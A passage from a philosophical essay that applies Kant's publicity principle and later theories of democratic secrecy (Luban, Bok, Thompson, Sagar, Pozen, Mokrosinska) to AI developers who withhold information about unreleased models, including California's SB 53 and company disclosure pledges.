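The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following David Luban, lists several possible meanings of "publicity". It could mean general knowledge, where each person knows of the policy or can find out. It could mean mutual knowledge, where each person also knows that the others know. Or it could mean that people critically debate the policy.

Knowing that others also know something matters more than it seems to. Suppose everyone in an office has noticed that the manager takes money from the holiday fund, but each of them thinks nobody else has. The manager may be safe for years, because anyone who accused him would expect to stand alone. Once someone mentions it over lunch and everyone else confirms it, they no longer expect to stand alone, and he is in trouble.

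Kant's examples differ in whether states need to know what other states know. The ruler who breaks his promises need only fear that other states will learn his policy, since each can then refuse to deal with him, whatever the others know. But the large state that plans to absorb a small one has to fear an alliance, and a state is unlikely to propose an alliance against a danger it thinks its neighbours haven't noticed. An AI developer could face both kinds of reaction. A hospital that learns of the developer's policy can repair its own network without waiting for anyone. A government might hesitate to restrict the developer if it believed no other government knew, because acting alone could give the lead to a company abroad.

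When we imagine a company's policy becoming public, it is best to imagine that everyone knows about it and knows that others do too. A policy that works only because people don't know what others know still relies on secrecy.

Defining publicity as debate seems richer, but according to the encyclopedia it is doubtful that this fits Kant's text, and it is hard to use in a test. If a policy only has to be fit for discussion, hardly any policy will fail. If people have to accept the policy after discussing it, the result depends on who takes part. For example, a town meeting may approve a bad plan because its opponents left early.

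### Real people and reasonable people

We also need to know what sort of people would learn of the policy. Davis's ideal public, which is rational and concerned with the general interest, fits Kant's formula but not his examples, as the encyclopedia points out. The small states that unite against the large one are protecting themselves, and their success depends on their strength and courage. An ideal public only judges and doesn't form alliances or cancel contracts, so it can't defeat anyone's plan. The encyclopedia concludes that Kant's argument from self-defeat doesn't apply to such a public.

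Two later philosophers have given versions of the requirement that rely less on defeat. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice for their own society. Under his publicity condition, they assume that everyone will know as much about the principles as if all had agreed to them. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) distinguishes this from two weaker conditions. One rules out only moral theories that imply no one should believe them, and the other also rules out those that imply some people shouldn't. Rawls asks for more because everyone could understand and follow a principle without this being widely known. He wants the principle to work well when people openly acknowledge it to one another.

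Rawls's condition therefore requires mutual knowledge. But it concerns whether common awareness of a principle would have good effects and help people cooperate, not whether it would defeat somebody's purpose. Rawls also wants people to be able to tell, at least roughly, whether others are complying. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this too strict. A couple can have a fair rule about housework if both make an honest effort to follow it, even if the wife can't check whether her husband's back really hurts too much for him to wash up. In any case, Rawls was writing about principles for a whole society, so we can't simply apply his condition to one company's policy.

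Sissela Bok's version is easier to apply. Bok, who wrote *Lying* (1978), wanted a procedure for people tempted to lie for what they think is a good reason. According to Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, they should first consult their own conscience, asking among other things whether a truthful alternative exists and how the lie would affect the general practice of telling the truth. They should then put their reasons to friends and colleagues. Because that isn't enough, they should also consult "persons of all allegiances", who differ from them in outlook and experience. The aim is a decision that a reasonable public would accept. If there is no time to ask anyone, they have to imagine what such people would say.

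Bok thinks this is necessary because liars are too easily persuaded by their own reasons. She describes a recruiter who invents unflattering rumours about job candidates, mentions them to referees to see how they react, and is proud of the method. The recruiter would presumably think less of it if a rumour about her reached her boss just before he decided on a promotion. Fullinwider adds that the recruiter's objection wouldn't settle the matter, because the people a policy harms are partial too. We have to ask what a reasonable public would say about the policy after hearing both sides.

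Directors who asked only their staff and investors about a plan to hide a model would have consulted only friends and colleagues. To follow Bok's advice, they would also have to hear from people like hospital managers and officials, or at least imagine honestly what those people would say. Bok was writing about lies, and silence is often easier to justify than a lie, but the directors would be as tempted as liars are to believe their own reasons.

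A director may object that the public knows too little about AI for its reaction to matter. In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), Luban describes confidence in ordinary people's ability to think about politics as the Enlightenment's article of faith. It replaced an older view, going back to Plato, that governments have to rely on noble lies. Luban also gives an argument that doesn't depend on faith, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Even if wise people are few, as leaders certainly are, it doesn't follow that the leaders are the wise ones. We need evidence that leaders know better before we let them ignore the public on those grounds. An AI company's directors surely know better than a nurse what their model can do, but they probably don't know better than she does how much risk her patients should bear.

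To find out whether publicity would defeat a policy, we have to predict what real people would do, given the power and information they would have. Their reaction bears on whether the policy is just only if reasonable people would share their grounds for reacting that way.

### Why failure might show injustice

Kant treats his principle as an axiom, so he doesn't try to prove that a policy is unjust if it would fail once made public. He gives a reason for taking universal opposition as a sign of injustice, but he gives only examples to show that self-defeat is also a sign of it.

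Bok's account of lying suggests one explanation. Liars benefit from a general practice of telling the truth, because nobody would believe them without it. They want other people to keep the practice going while they make an exception for themselves, and they can't announce this because the others would stop trusting them. On this view, a policy that needs secrecy is often unfair because it is a policy of free riding. This explains very well what is wrong with Kant's promise-breaking ruler, who relies on the trust that other people's kept promises have built up. It explains less about the large state, which exploits its neighbours' lack of preparation more than their good conduct.

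Publicity can also defeat a policy for innocent reasons. Suppose a hospital allocates kidneys by a complicated formula that is the fairest available. When the hospital publishes it, people find it confusing, suspect a trick and stop registering as donors. The policy can't achieve its purpose in public, but people's distrust of the formula doesn't make it unfair.

Eggleston discusses a similar problem for whole moral theories. Act utilitarianism holds that we should always do whatever produces the most happiness. A society that believed this might well be less happy than one that followed ordinary morality, because people would waste time on calculations and bend the results in their own favour. For example, someone might cheat on his taxes to buy a television and tell himself that he was stimulating the economy. Act utilitarianism might therefore require people to believe some other theory.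 Eggleston argues that this doesn't refute it, and that insisting that a correct moral theory must be one people can publicly accept begs the question. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, argues by contrast that a moral theory has to face public scrutiny to be justified at all.

We don't have to settle that dispute to judge a company's policy. A person could agree with Eggleston about moral theories and still think that a firm owes an account of itself to people whose rights it puts at stake. But his example shows that an idea can do badly in public because of people's weaknesses rather than any fault in the idea.

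Luban's condition deals with this problem by counting a policy's defeat against the policy only if the grounds for frustrating it are at least partly morally justifiable. The kidney formula passes, because disliking complexity is not a moral ground for frustrating it. The ruler's policy on promises fails, because a state is entitled to refuse a partner who means to keep his word only when it suits him. The large state's policy also fails, because its neighbours are justified in defending themselves.

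In Heron's case, rivals would work faster if they knew the developer's policy, and officials might intervene. The rivals mainly want to win, an ordinary wish that gives them no complaint against the developer. An official who wants hospitals to have time to repair their networks is defending people's safety. Luban's "at least in part" means that the official's reasons can be enough to make the policy's failure a sign of injustice, even if the rivals do more to defeat the policy. If only the rivals reacted, its failure would not be a sign of injustice.

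The condition is somewhat circular, because if we can already tell that people would have good grounds for stopping a policy, we seem to know that it is unjust before we imagine anyone finding out about it. The test therefore can't detect injustice without moral judgement. But Luban only requires us to judge whether particular people, such as the hospital managers, would be justified in reacting as they would, which is narrower than judging the whole policy. Imagining publicity also helps us identify those people. The directors may never have thought about hospitals until they had to list who would want to stop them.

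### Kant's argument against rebellion

Kant's first example shows how badly the test can go wrong without Luban's condition. He asks whether a people may overthrow a tyrant. He accepts that the tyrant has violated their rights and that deposing him would do him no injustice, but he still thinks it is wrong in the highest degree for subjects to seek their rights this way.

Kant's argument that rebellion fails the publicity test starts from the founding of the state. If the people announced then that they might sometimes use force against their ruler, they would be claiming lawful power over him, and so he wouldn't be the ruler. Without a ruler there would be no state, and the people's purpose was to found one. The maxim of rebellion therefore makes its own purpose impossible once people acknowledge it openly.

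Silvestrini (2026), in *Weapon of Mass Distraction*, reads this as an argument about contradiction. A constitution that created a sovereign and also let the people destroy him would set up two legitimate powers over one community. Silvestrini connects this with Kant's remarks on the revolution of 1688, in which the English drove out King James II. In a 1793 essay, Kant observed that the British constitution made no mention of what the people could do if a monarch violated the settlement of 1688, and that the revolutionaries preferred to say James had abdicated voluntarily, though they had forced him out. On Silvestrini's reading, they needed this false story because an open right to depose kings would have made their constitution contradict itself.

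According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument assumes that nobody counts as the head of a state if the people may ever use force against him, and that a state can't exist without such a head. Both assumptions are doubtful. Germany's constitution openly gives Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available, and Germany still has a government.

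There is also a simpler argument against the rebels. If they published their plans, the tyrant would arrest them, so they have to keep the plans secret. On the plain test (the one without Luban's condition), this makes their maxim unjust. Luban's condition gives a much better answer, because the tyrant wants to go on violating the rebels' rights and has no morally justifiable grounds for stopping them.

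In Kant's version, the contradiction is supposed to defeat the rebels' policy without anyone stepping in to stop them. But we can still ask why people founding a state would refuse to write a right of rebellion into its constitution. They would have excellent reasons to refuse an unlimited right, since any faction that lost a vote could then take up arms, but far less reason to refuse a right to resist a ruler who murders his subjects and whom no court can remove. So the plain test seems right about some rebellions but wrong about the one Kant describes, in which the people really have suffered injustice.

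Employees who secretly collect evidence that their employer is hiding a dangerous system would fail the plain test, because the employer would stop them if it knew. Under Luban's condition, we would first ask whether the employer had a good reason to stop them.

### A developer with nothing to fear

Kant's ruler, unlike his rebels, doesn't need secrecy. He can announce that he will put the leaders of any rebellion to death, even if they believe he broke the law first, because his power is irresistible and the announcement won't defeat his purpose. Kant admits that the same is true of anyone with decidedly superior power. The encyclopedia draws the uncomfortable conclusion that the more powerful a despot is, the more of his maxims will pass the test. It also applies this to the large state. If other states are unlikely to intervene, the large state can announce that it means to annex its neighbour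 and then do so.

An AI developer could be in the same position if it were years ahead of its rivals and governments depended on its systems to collect taxes and run their armies. Its policy might be to hide what its newest models can do until no official can restrict them, even though this leaves hospitals unable to prepare. If the policy became public, patients, officials and rivals would be furious, but nobody could catch up with the developer or do without it. The policy would still achieve its purpose, so it passes the plain test.

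Luban's condition doesn't help here. It tells us which defeats to disregard, and this developer suffers no defeat.

Kant's other sign of injustice, universal opposition, looks more promising, because people can oppose a plan without being able to stop it. But among real people the opposition wouldn't be universal. The developer's shareholders would probably welcome the policy, and some of its customers would keep quiet to stay on good terms with it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article argues that necessary opposition hardly makes sense unless Kant has an ideal public in mind. In an ideal public, a shareholder has to consider the general interest and can't approve the policy just because it will raise her dividend. Reasonable people who judged this way would oppose leaving hospitals defenceless so that a company can escape the law, however powerful the company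 was.

Kant himself probably would not use the sign like this. If opposition were enough to make a maxim incompatible with publicity, an unjust maxim would be incompatible with it no matter who held it, and Kant would have had no reason to make an exception for the powerful. His remark about superior power suggests that he thought opposition mattered only when it could harm the agent. So we can use his principle to condemn the dominant developer's concealment only if we add something closer to Bok's appeal to a reasonable public.

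This addition makes the test harder to apply. Kant promised a thought experiment that anyone could easily carry out, and it is fairly easy to predict that small states will unite against a large one. It is harder to decide what reasonable people would accept, and two honest people may disagree about it. The addition still seems worthwhile, because without it a company could make its policies pass just by becoming harder to resist.

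Few companies are dominant over everyone. A developer might have to fear a large government but not a hospital, which has no way to punish it. Its policy could then survive publicity because the people the policy endangers are the least able to respond. So if a policy seems likely to survive, we should check whether that is because those people would have no serious complaint or because they would have no power. If they would have no power, its survival is very weak evidence that the policy is acceptable.

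### Defeat and mere cost

Most companies are weaker than this, and publicity would do them at least some damage, but that alone doesn't show that it would defeat their policies. Publicity defeats a policy if the company can no longer achieve the purpose stated in its maxim. If the company can still achieve that purpose, but later or with less profit, publicity has only damaged the policy. Losing almost any business secret would harm the business, which is usually why the business keeps it. If we counted every harm as a defeat, nearly all commercial secrecy would fail the plain test.

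An example with invented figures shows the difference. A developer expects to finish a new AI system on 1 July, and its closest rival expects to finish six months later, on 1 January. The developer tells nobody outside the company what the system can do. Then its policy of silence becomes public. The rival hurries and will finish on 1 November, which cuts the developer's lead to four months. Officials and hospitals object, and dealing with their objections delays the developer by three months, until 1 October, which cuts its lead to one month.

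We can't yet tell whether publicity has defeated the policy, because we don't know what the silence was for. Suppose that it had one of three purposes, and that people would react in the same way to each. (In reality they would probably mind some of these purposes more than others.)

If the developer wanted to guard the system's weights, publicity has shortened its lead by five months but hasn't defeated that purpose. A thief who learns that the company keeps quiet about its systems doesn't learn how to get past its security. The lost months may still matter a great deal to the company for other reasons.

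Or the developer might have wanted to earn a return on a new training method. Say the method cost $30 million to develop and brings in $40 million for every month the developer is ahead. A six-month lead would bring in $240 million, for a profit of $210 million. If publicity cuts the lead to one month, the method brings in $40 million, for a profit of $10 million. The directors would no doubt call losing about 95% of the profit a disaster, but the developer has still earned a return, so publicity has not defeated the policy.

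This result depends on the figures and on describing the purpose honestly. If the directors would never have developed the method for a profit of only $10 million, their real purpose was to earn a good deal more, and publicity may have defeated it. If the method had cost $50 million, the one-month lead would have meant a loss of $10 million. The rival's hurry and the objections would have caused that loss together, since the developer would still have made a profit if only one of them had happened. We would then have to ask, as Luban suggests, whether the objectors had justifiable grounds.

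Finally, the developer might have kept silent to finish before anyone could object. It still finishes on 1 October, a month ahead of its rival, but by then people have objected and delayed it by three months. Publicity has defeated this purpose, and would have done so even if the delay had been a week. The developer can't make up for this by working faster or spending more, because it wanted other people to find out too late.

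Whether this defeat is a sign of injustice depends on why people objected. A hospital that asks for time to repair its network before the system is finished has a good reason to obstruct the developer. Someone who just finds the technology distasteful doesn't, and if only such people had objected, the developer could fairly say that the defeat was no evidence that its policy was unjust.

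## When the secret is kept but the rule of secrecy is public

Patients in a drug trial often don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill. The researchers keep this from them because people who know they are taking the drug may expect to feel better, and then report that they do. The researchers aren't deceiving the patients, because they told them before the trial began that they wouldn't know which pill they had, and explained why.

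An AI developer could similarly keep certain facts about its unreleased models secret but publish its rule for deciding which facts to keep secret, along with its reasons. Outsiders could then judge the rule without learning the secrets.

### Thompson's two conditions

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the best-known defence of secrecy on these terms in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He starts from a conflict within democracy. Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about, but some policies they would want stop working once everyone knows about them. Officials can't resolve this by asking the public about such a policy, because describing it would reveal it. According to Pozen's law review article *Deep Secrecy* (2010), Thompson calls this the "Heisenberg uncertainty principle". The name refers to the idea, popularly associated with the physicist, that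 observing a thing disturbs it.

Thompson's solution is to ask citizens about the rule instead. Dorota Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two conditions in his essay: the secrecy must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy". First-order secrecy means keeping a particular fact secret, such as what a spy has discovered. Second-order publicity means being open about the rule under which officials keep such facts secret and the reasons for it.

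Thompson and Amy Gutmann spelled out what this involves in a 1996 book, in a passage that *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, by Sagar, quotes. A government may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is withholding details. Citizens can then decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and review the details after the government has carried it out. Sagar explains that a president who wanted secret prisons would need the public's approval to have them, but wouldn't have to discuss any particular one.

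David Luban reaches a similar position from Kant's principle, since the police department in his example can say that it uses undercover officers without naming them. But a public rule isn't always defensible. If the department announced that it kept all its activities secret, people could judge the rule and would find it a bad one.

A developer passes Kant's test if its unpublished rule could be public, but Thompson's second-order publicity requires the developer to actually publish the rule. Directors who have already checked the rule in private might wonder why they should also publish it. Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers that the best way to get officials to adopt policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that their policies will withstand it. Directors will probably read a rule more critically if they know they have to publish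 it. Outsiders can also compare a published rule with what the company does.

### Refusing to confirm or deny

Sometimes even admitting that a secret exists can seem to reveal too much. In the 1970s the CIA used a ship called the Glomar Explorer to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's attempts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. American lawyers still call this a Glomar response.

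A Glomar response only works if the agency gives it whether or not the records exist. Suppose people ask a developer whether its unreleased model can break into each of 100 widely used programs. If the developer answers "no" for 95 of them and declines to comment on the other five, attackers know which five to study. To protect those five, it has to decline to comment on all 100, including the 95 that the model can't break into.

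The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that an agency can publish a rule of secrecy even for cases where it won't reveal whether a document exists. These cases seem to violate second-order publicity, because the public can't tell whether there is a secret. Under the proposed rule, an agency with a legitimate ground for withholding a document may refuse to give that ground or admit that the document exists, if doing so would undermine the purpose of withholding it. Publishing the rule doesn't defeat it, because the rule doesn't reveal which documents exist.

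The encyclopedia requires that the public be able to discuss which grounds for refusal are legitimate, that procedures check the agency's use of those grounds, and that the state not deny that it sometimes acts on grounds it won't reveal. This last condition separates a Glomar response from the view of Henry Sidgwick, who thought that utilitarians might have to keep even their belief in secrecy fairly secret. It also rules out lying. If the CIA had falsely said that it had no such records, it would have misled readers of its published rule about how it applied the rule.

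Sagar doubts that conditions like these are enough. If giving reasons for a secret can itself do damage, the people keeping the secret will normally be the ones who estimate that damage, and they can decide that every reason is too dangerous to give. He writes that for about half a century the American government refused requests for even the most general information about its intelligence budget. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told Congress that releasing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that the debate would soon expose the details.

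Congress has since required the government to publish the total, and the government has done so for years while keeping most of the breakdown secret. So Colby seems to have been too pessimistic. His apparent mistake supports Sagar's worry, though, because for decades officials like Colby had the final say on how much harm publishing the figure would do.

A developer can reduce this problem by refusing only the questions whose answers would do harm. It is reasonable to refuse "Can your model break into this hospital's booking system?", because attackers would learn from a "yes" where to look. Refusing "Do you have any unreleased model that can break into hospital networks?" is much harder to justify. Attackers could do little with a "yes", but every hospital would know to check its defences. A developer that says "no comment" to both is using a good reason for silence about the first question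 to avoid answering the second.

### Five requirements for a developer

Drug trials have safeguards besides the patients' consent. A committee outside the research team can often look at the results while the trial is running and recommend stopping it. If a patient falls seriously ill, her doctor can find out which pill she was taking. When the trial ends, the researchers reveal who took what. An AI developer that wants the public to accept its secrecy needs similar safeguards.

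The first is a published list of what the developer withholds. Pozen describes the Swedish system, in which government departments keep an official register of their documents, and suggests a less ambitious register that lists only types of document. A developer could list types of information, such as the results of tests for hacking ability. The list is needed partly because most ways of challenging secrecy depend on it. Pozen points out that freedom of information requests and lawsuits are of little use to people who don't know what to ask for.

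Each item on the list needs its own reason. If the company gives "safety and commercial reasons" for the whole list, readers face the same difficulty as with GPT-4 and can't tell which reason applies to the hacking tests.

Someone independent then has to read the full version, because outsiders can't check whether a reason for withholding something is true without seeing what was withheld. According to Pozen, the variety of people who know a government secret matters more than their number. Three readers outside a company's bonus scheme are therefore a stronger check than a hundred employees in it.

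The secrecy should also have an end date. Sagar quotes the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that publicity usually stops doing harm at some point but never stops doing good. Bentham made an exception for defence and foreign relations, where he could hardly see any limit to how long officials might need secrecy. A developer might say the same about its weights. It can then set a date for review instead, much as Poland reviews classified documents every five years, according to Mokrosinska. Disclosure also has to come early enough for people to act on what they learn. Pozen imagines the CIA plotting to assassinate a prime minister and telling the public immediately afterwards, which would be prompt but too late to be useful.

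Finally, there has to be a way to contest the decision. A hospital that thinks it needs a withheld test result should be able to ask someone other than the company's lawyers to look at the case again.

The table compares what a developer could publish to meet these requirements with California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers that the governor approved on 29 September 2025. The developer in the table withholds the same figures as the developer of the hypothetical Heron, but for a more innocent reason.

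| Requirement | What a developer could publish | What SB 53's redaction clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| A list of what is withheld | "We withhold figures on how much, if at all, our unreleased models speed up our research." | The developer must describe the character of each redaction in the documents it publishes. |
| A reason for each item | "Rivals could use the figures to work out which of our methods are worth copying." | The developer must justify the redaction, as far as the concerns behind it allow. |
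| An independent reader | "An outside evaluator sees the figures every month and publishes her view of our reasons for withholding them." | The clause appoints no reader, but the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. |
| An end date | "We will publish the figures after six months unless the evaluator publicly agrees to a delay." | None. |
| A way to contest the decision | "Anyone whose safety may depend on the figures can ask the evaluator for a review, and she will reply within 30 days." | No special procedure. |

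Heron's developer couldn't fill in the second row honestly, because officials would react to its real reason. The developer would have to leave the row blank or make up a reason, and an independent reader might notice that the invented reason didn't fit the company's internal plans.

### California's law and the companies' pledges

SB 53 comes closest to second-order publicity in requiring developers to explain their redactions. Developers may redact published documents to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to justify a redaction only as far as those concerns permit, which allows something like a Glomar response and lets the developer initially decide how much explanation is safe.

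Some of the grounds are also uncertain. Martinez (2025) points out that the clause protects the developer's own trade secrets but not other companies'. To hide a supplier's secret, a developer would have to argue that federal or state law requires it, and it isn't clear which arguments would succeed or how much they would let the developer remove.

The clause also covers only documents that the law requires developers to publish. If a fact doesn't belong in any of those documents, the developer doesn't have to explain its absence. The California Legislature partly addressed this gap for unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. A body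 outside the company therefore receives information about these risks, but in summaries that the company writes.

The legislators also had to practise some second-order publicity. California's constitution requires any law that limits public access to official records to include findings that show what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protecting. SB 53 includes such findings, according to the legislation tracker Plural Policy (2025), so Californians can read why their representatives kept developers' summaries from them.

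Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in February 2026, commits the company to publishing Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, with some redactions. In certain circumstances, Anthropic also appoints outside experts, who read the report with few or no redactions and publish a review of the company's reasoning. This goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because the public gets an assessment from someone outside the company who has read most or all of the redacted material. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewers and can change its own policy.

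In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same month to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could see much more than the reader of a finished report, including an alarming test result that the report left out. But her presence does little for second-order publicity unless she can tell the public when she thinks the company is withholding something for a bad reason. If she can speak only to the company, she learns the secret without making the rule of secrecy any more public.

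The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor checks whether a company follows its own procedures. If the procedure is to tell officials nothing about unreleased models, she could truthfully report that the company complies. To be the independent reader that second-order publicity calls for, she would also have to assess whether the procedure is justified.

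### A public rule that prepares nobody

A developer could meet all five requirements and still publish a rule so broad that it would allow almost any concealment, such as "we withhold information that could cause harm if released." This is the level-of-generality problem again. Sagar expects officials who don't want to explain themselves to answer citizens' demands for reasons with similarly broad ones.

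Pozen shows that the problem goes beyond vague wording, because a public rule of secrecy can cover secrets that few people would guess exist. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was keeping military plans secret, and they had good reason to accept this. They could guess that the plans included which German cities to bomb. But almost nobody could have guessed that the same rule also covered the development of an atomic bomb and radiation experiments on human beings.

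So we can test a rule by asking whether its readers would be surprised by the kind of thing it hides. Someone who reads that a developer withholds "details that would help attackers" would expect this to cover the exact steps for breaking into a network, but not the fact that a model had taken over most of the company's research. If the developer wants to conceal that too, it should add an entry to its list and say why. It can word the entry without confirming that any such model exists, as the developer in the table does by writing "how much, if at all".

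Pozen also suggests making governments disclose how they interpret the law, because what officials think they are allowed to do is a good guide to what they will do. How a company interprets its own promises is a good guide for the same reason. Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for dangerous abilities before "deployment", and its lawyers privately decide that using a model inside the company doesn't count as deployment. Readers will think the promise covers more than it does. Publishing the lawyers' interpretation would correct this without revealing anything about a particular model.

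Even with these measures, no one could predict every secret from the rule. Pozen admits that lawmakers can't foresee everything voters will later need to know, and that very detailed reporting requirements cost a lot to follow and may expose what the secrecy was meant to protect. A developer may discover an ability that nobody had thought to list. It can still be expected to update the list, and an independent reader could notice if it didn't.

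### A reader who stops objecting

The independent reader may fail too. She depends on the company for access and perhaps for her fee, and she sees only the files it shows her. After a year of friendly contact with its staff, she may find the company's reasons more convincing than she should.

Sagar gives examples from government. When the press revealed that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretapping without warrants, most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had known nothing about it. Senator Ron Wyden, a member, took to joking, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." American courts can examine classified documents and order the government to release them, but they have usually deferred to officials' predictions of harm.

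Sagar thinks better committees wouldn't solve the problem. A member of an ordinary committee who suspects wrongdoing can tell the public, but a member of a secret one can't, because letting any member disclose secrets on her own would defeat the purpose of having a committee decide. A majority from the president's party may protect him, and a majority from the other party may leak whatever embarrasses him. Citizens can't tell which is happening, so Sagar concludes that they lack a good reason to trust the overseers.

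Mokrosinska replies with proposals from scholars of intelligence oversight. In Germany, the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the oversight committee, so that the opposition can check whether the government is using the intelligence services for its own political ends. Independent experts could take over where parties are too partisan. Another proposal is to conduct oversight in stages, where a small group sees the secret first and can vote to pass it to a different group. Mokrosinska also mentions giving overseers the power to demand documents, because a committee that relies on an agency's goodwill will see what the agency chooses to show it.

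A developer could adapt some of this by choosing one reader and letting a hospital association or a government agency choose another. Either reader could refer a worrying secret to a regulator, even if the other disagreed.

The two readers could also disagree with the company in public without disclosing anything. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a statement such as "I have read the withheld test results, and I don't think the company's reasons justify withholding them." Citizens still couldn't check a reader's judgement for themselves, which is why Sagar doubts that they have good reason to trust overseers, but they would have some warning. A reader also has a reason to be careful if the developer has to publish the test results in a year, because everyone will then be able to see whether she was right to approve the secrecy. That reason disappears if the company can keep postponing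 the date. Sagar describes how an order by President Bush let sitting presidents withhold their predecessors' papers, shortly before papers from the Reagan years were due to become public. To prevent repeated postponement, the developer in the table needs the reader's public agreement to any delay.

### Agreeing to a rule without knowing what it hides

Patients in a drug trial agree not to know which pill they are taking, but they haven't agreed to take one that the researchers know is poisonous, even though the rule of secrecy would also hide that from them. In the same way, citizens who accept a rule allowing some secrets haven't accepted everything that officials might do under it.

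Pozen thinks consent to a rule can still have some value despite this. People can decide in advance how much openness to give up, even if they can't judge until later whether they approve of what officials did. He compares this to a self-governing people binding itself by laws. But he thinks it works only if people can form some idea of what they are giving up, which is another reason for a rule that prepares them for the secrets it covers.

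Mokrosinska offers a more ambitious defence. She builds on Thompson's remark that some of the best reasons for secrecy come from the same democratic values as the reasons against it. She tries to show that whatever gives people a right to know what their government does also limits that right.

Mokrosinska considers two grounds for a right to government information. The first is that it is a human right, because people need information to run their own lives and governments now hold much of it. But people disagree about what they need. Some would include surveillance programmes, and others would add diplomatic cables or even ministers' medical records. In practice, legislatures settle this through freedom of information laws, which open some records and exempt others, so the same decision sets both the right and its limits. Mokrosinska finds support for this in a 2013 case at the European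 Court of Human Rights. The court ruled against Serbia because its intelligence agency had refused to give a campaign group information that the country's information commissioner had ordered it to release.

This shows that someone has to draw a line, but not that any particular line is fair. A government could exempt nearly everything and claim it was only specifying the right. Mokrosinska can answer that laws lose their authority if they violate values such as justice and equality, but people then have to know enough about the secrets to tell whether the laws do.

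On the second ground, the right belongs to citizens. Officials act on their behalf, so citizens are entitled to know what officials are doing. But citizens also give officials authority to make decisions that bind them even when they disagree. If the speed limit is 70, a driver has to keep to it even if she thinks 80 would be better. Mokrosinska infers that citizens authorise officials to decide within certain limits, rather than authorising each decision separately. Citizens therefore need to know the limits but not the details of every policy, so a policy can be legitimate even if officials keep its details secret.

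The driver at least knows the speed limit and can campaign to change it. Mokrosinska answers that citizens can control secret policies in other ways, through oversight committees and later disclosure, and she makes the authority of those policies depend on such controls. Her argument is therefore only as strong as the controls, and Sagar has shown how they can fail. She also limits the argument to secrets that citizens know officials are keeping. An order can't bind people until it reaches them, so a restriction that citizens have never heard of can't give officials authority over them.

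An AI developer can't simply use this second argument. Nobody elected OpenAI or Anthropic, and a hospital that has never dealt with either company hasn't authorized it to decide what the hospital may know. A legislature can supply some of that authority. When California's elected representatives let developers redact trade secrets, they acted for Californians. But a hospital patient in Lisbon had no vote in California, and for people like her the developer has to show that a reasonable public would accept its rule.

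The first argument carries over better because it depends on what people need rather than on whom they have authorised. A hospital needs to know that a model can break into networks like its own so that it can repair its network. It also needs the developer to hide the exact steps from thieves. The hospital's safety is a reason for both the disclosure and the concealment, and the developer can explain both to the hospital openly. But this argument defends only secrets that protect the people they are kept from. A developer that hides the model's existence from the hospital to stay ahead of its rivals needs a different argument.

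## Judging secrecy kept for security

A developer may keep secrets to stop people from stealing or misusing its models. Under the rules for wording a maxim, its policy might read: "We withhold the weights of our dangerous models, and the details of any attack those models can carry out, from everyone we haven't vetted, so that nobody can steal or misuse them. Other researchers lose the chance to study the models freely. We publish each flaw our models find once the software's maker has repaired it, and we review everything else we withhold once a year."

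Publishing this policy wouldn't defeat it. A jeweller can put up a sign saying that she tells nobody the combination of her safe without helping burglars open it.

Suppose the policy failed because a gang learned from the announcement that the company had something worth stealing. The gang has no morally justifiable grounds for getting around the policy, so under Luban's condition its success would show only that the company needs better security, not that the policy is unjust. An academic who wants to study the model has a more legitimate complaint. But reading the policy doesn't help her get the weights, and the developer can meet her complaint by vetting her and letting her use the model under supervision.

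A policy of withholding facts that would help attackers easily passes the publicity test. Deciding which facts the policy covers is harder, since almost anything about a model might help some attacker.

### What an attacker could use

A model's weights are the clearest case for secrecy. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A hospital that wants to find flaws in its own software doesn't need the weights, because the developer can let it use the model without handing over a copy. Developers can also be open about guarding the weights. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger protection and encryption for the company's weights without revealing how to decrypt them.

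Usable vulnerabilities, which are unrepaired flaws that a model has found in other people's software, are nearly as clear. Computer security researchers already have a practice for handling them. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, waits for a repair, and then makes the flaw public. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a paper on what AI developers can learn from computer security, calls this coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

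Anthropic added a refinement in April 2026, when it said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was publishing a cryptographic hash of the details of many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Outsiders can then check that Anthropic had found these flaws when it said it had, but not whether it left others out.

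The security case for keeping training methods secret is less clear. A method might help a hostile government build a dangerous model, and no hospital needs it to repair its network. But developers also have a commercial reason to keep methods from rivals, so a developer that cites security should be able to say what dangerous thing the method would let someone build.

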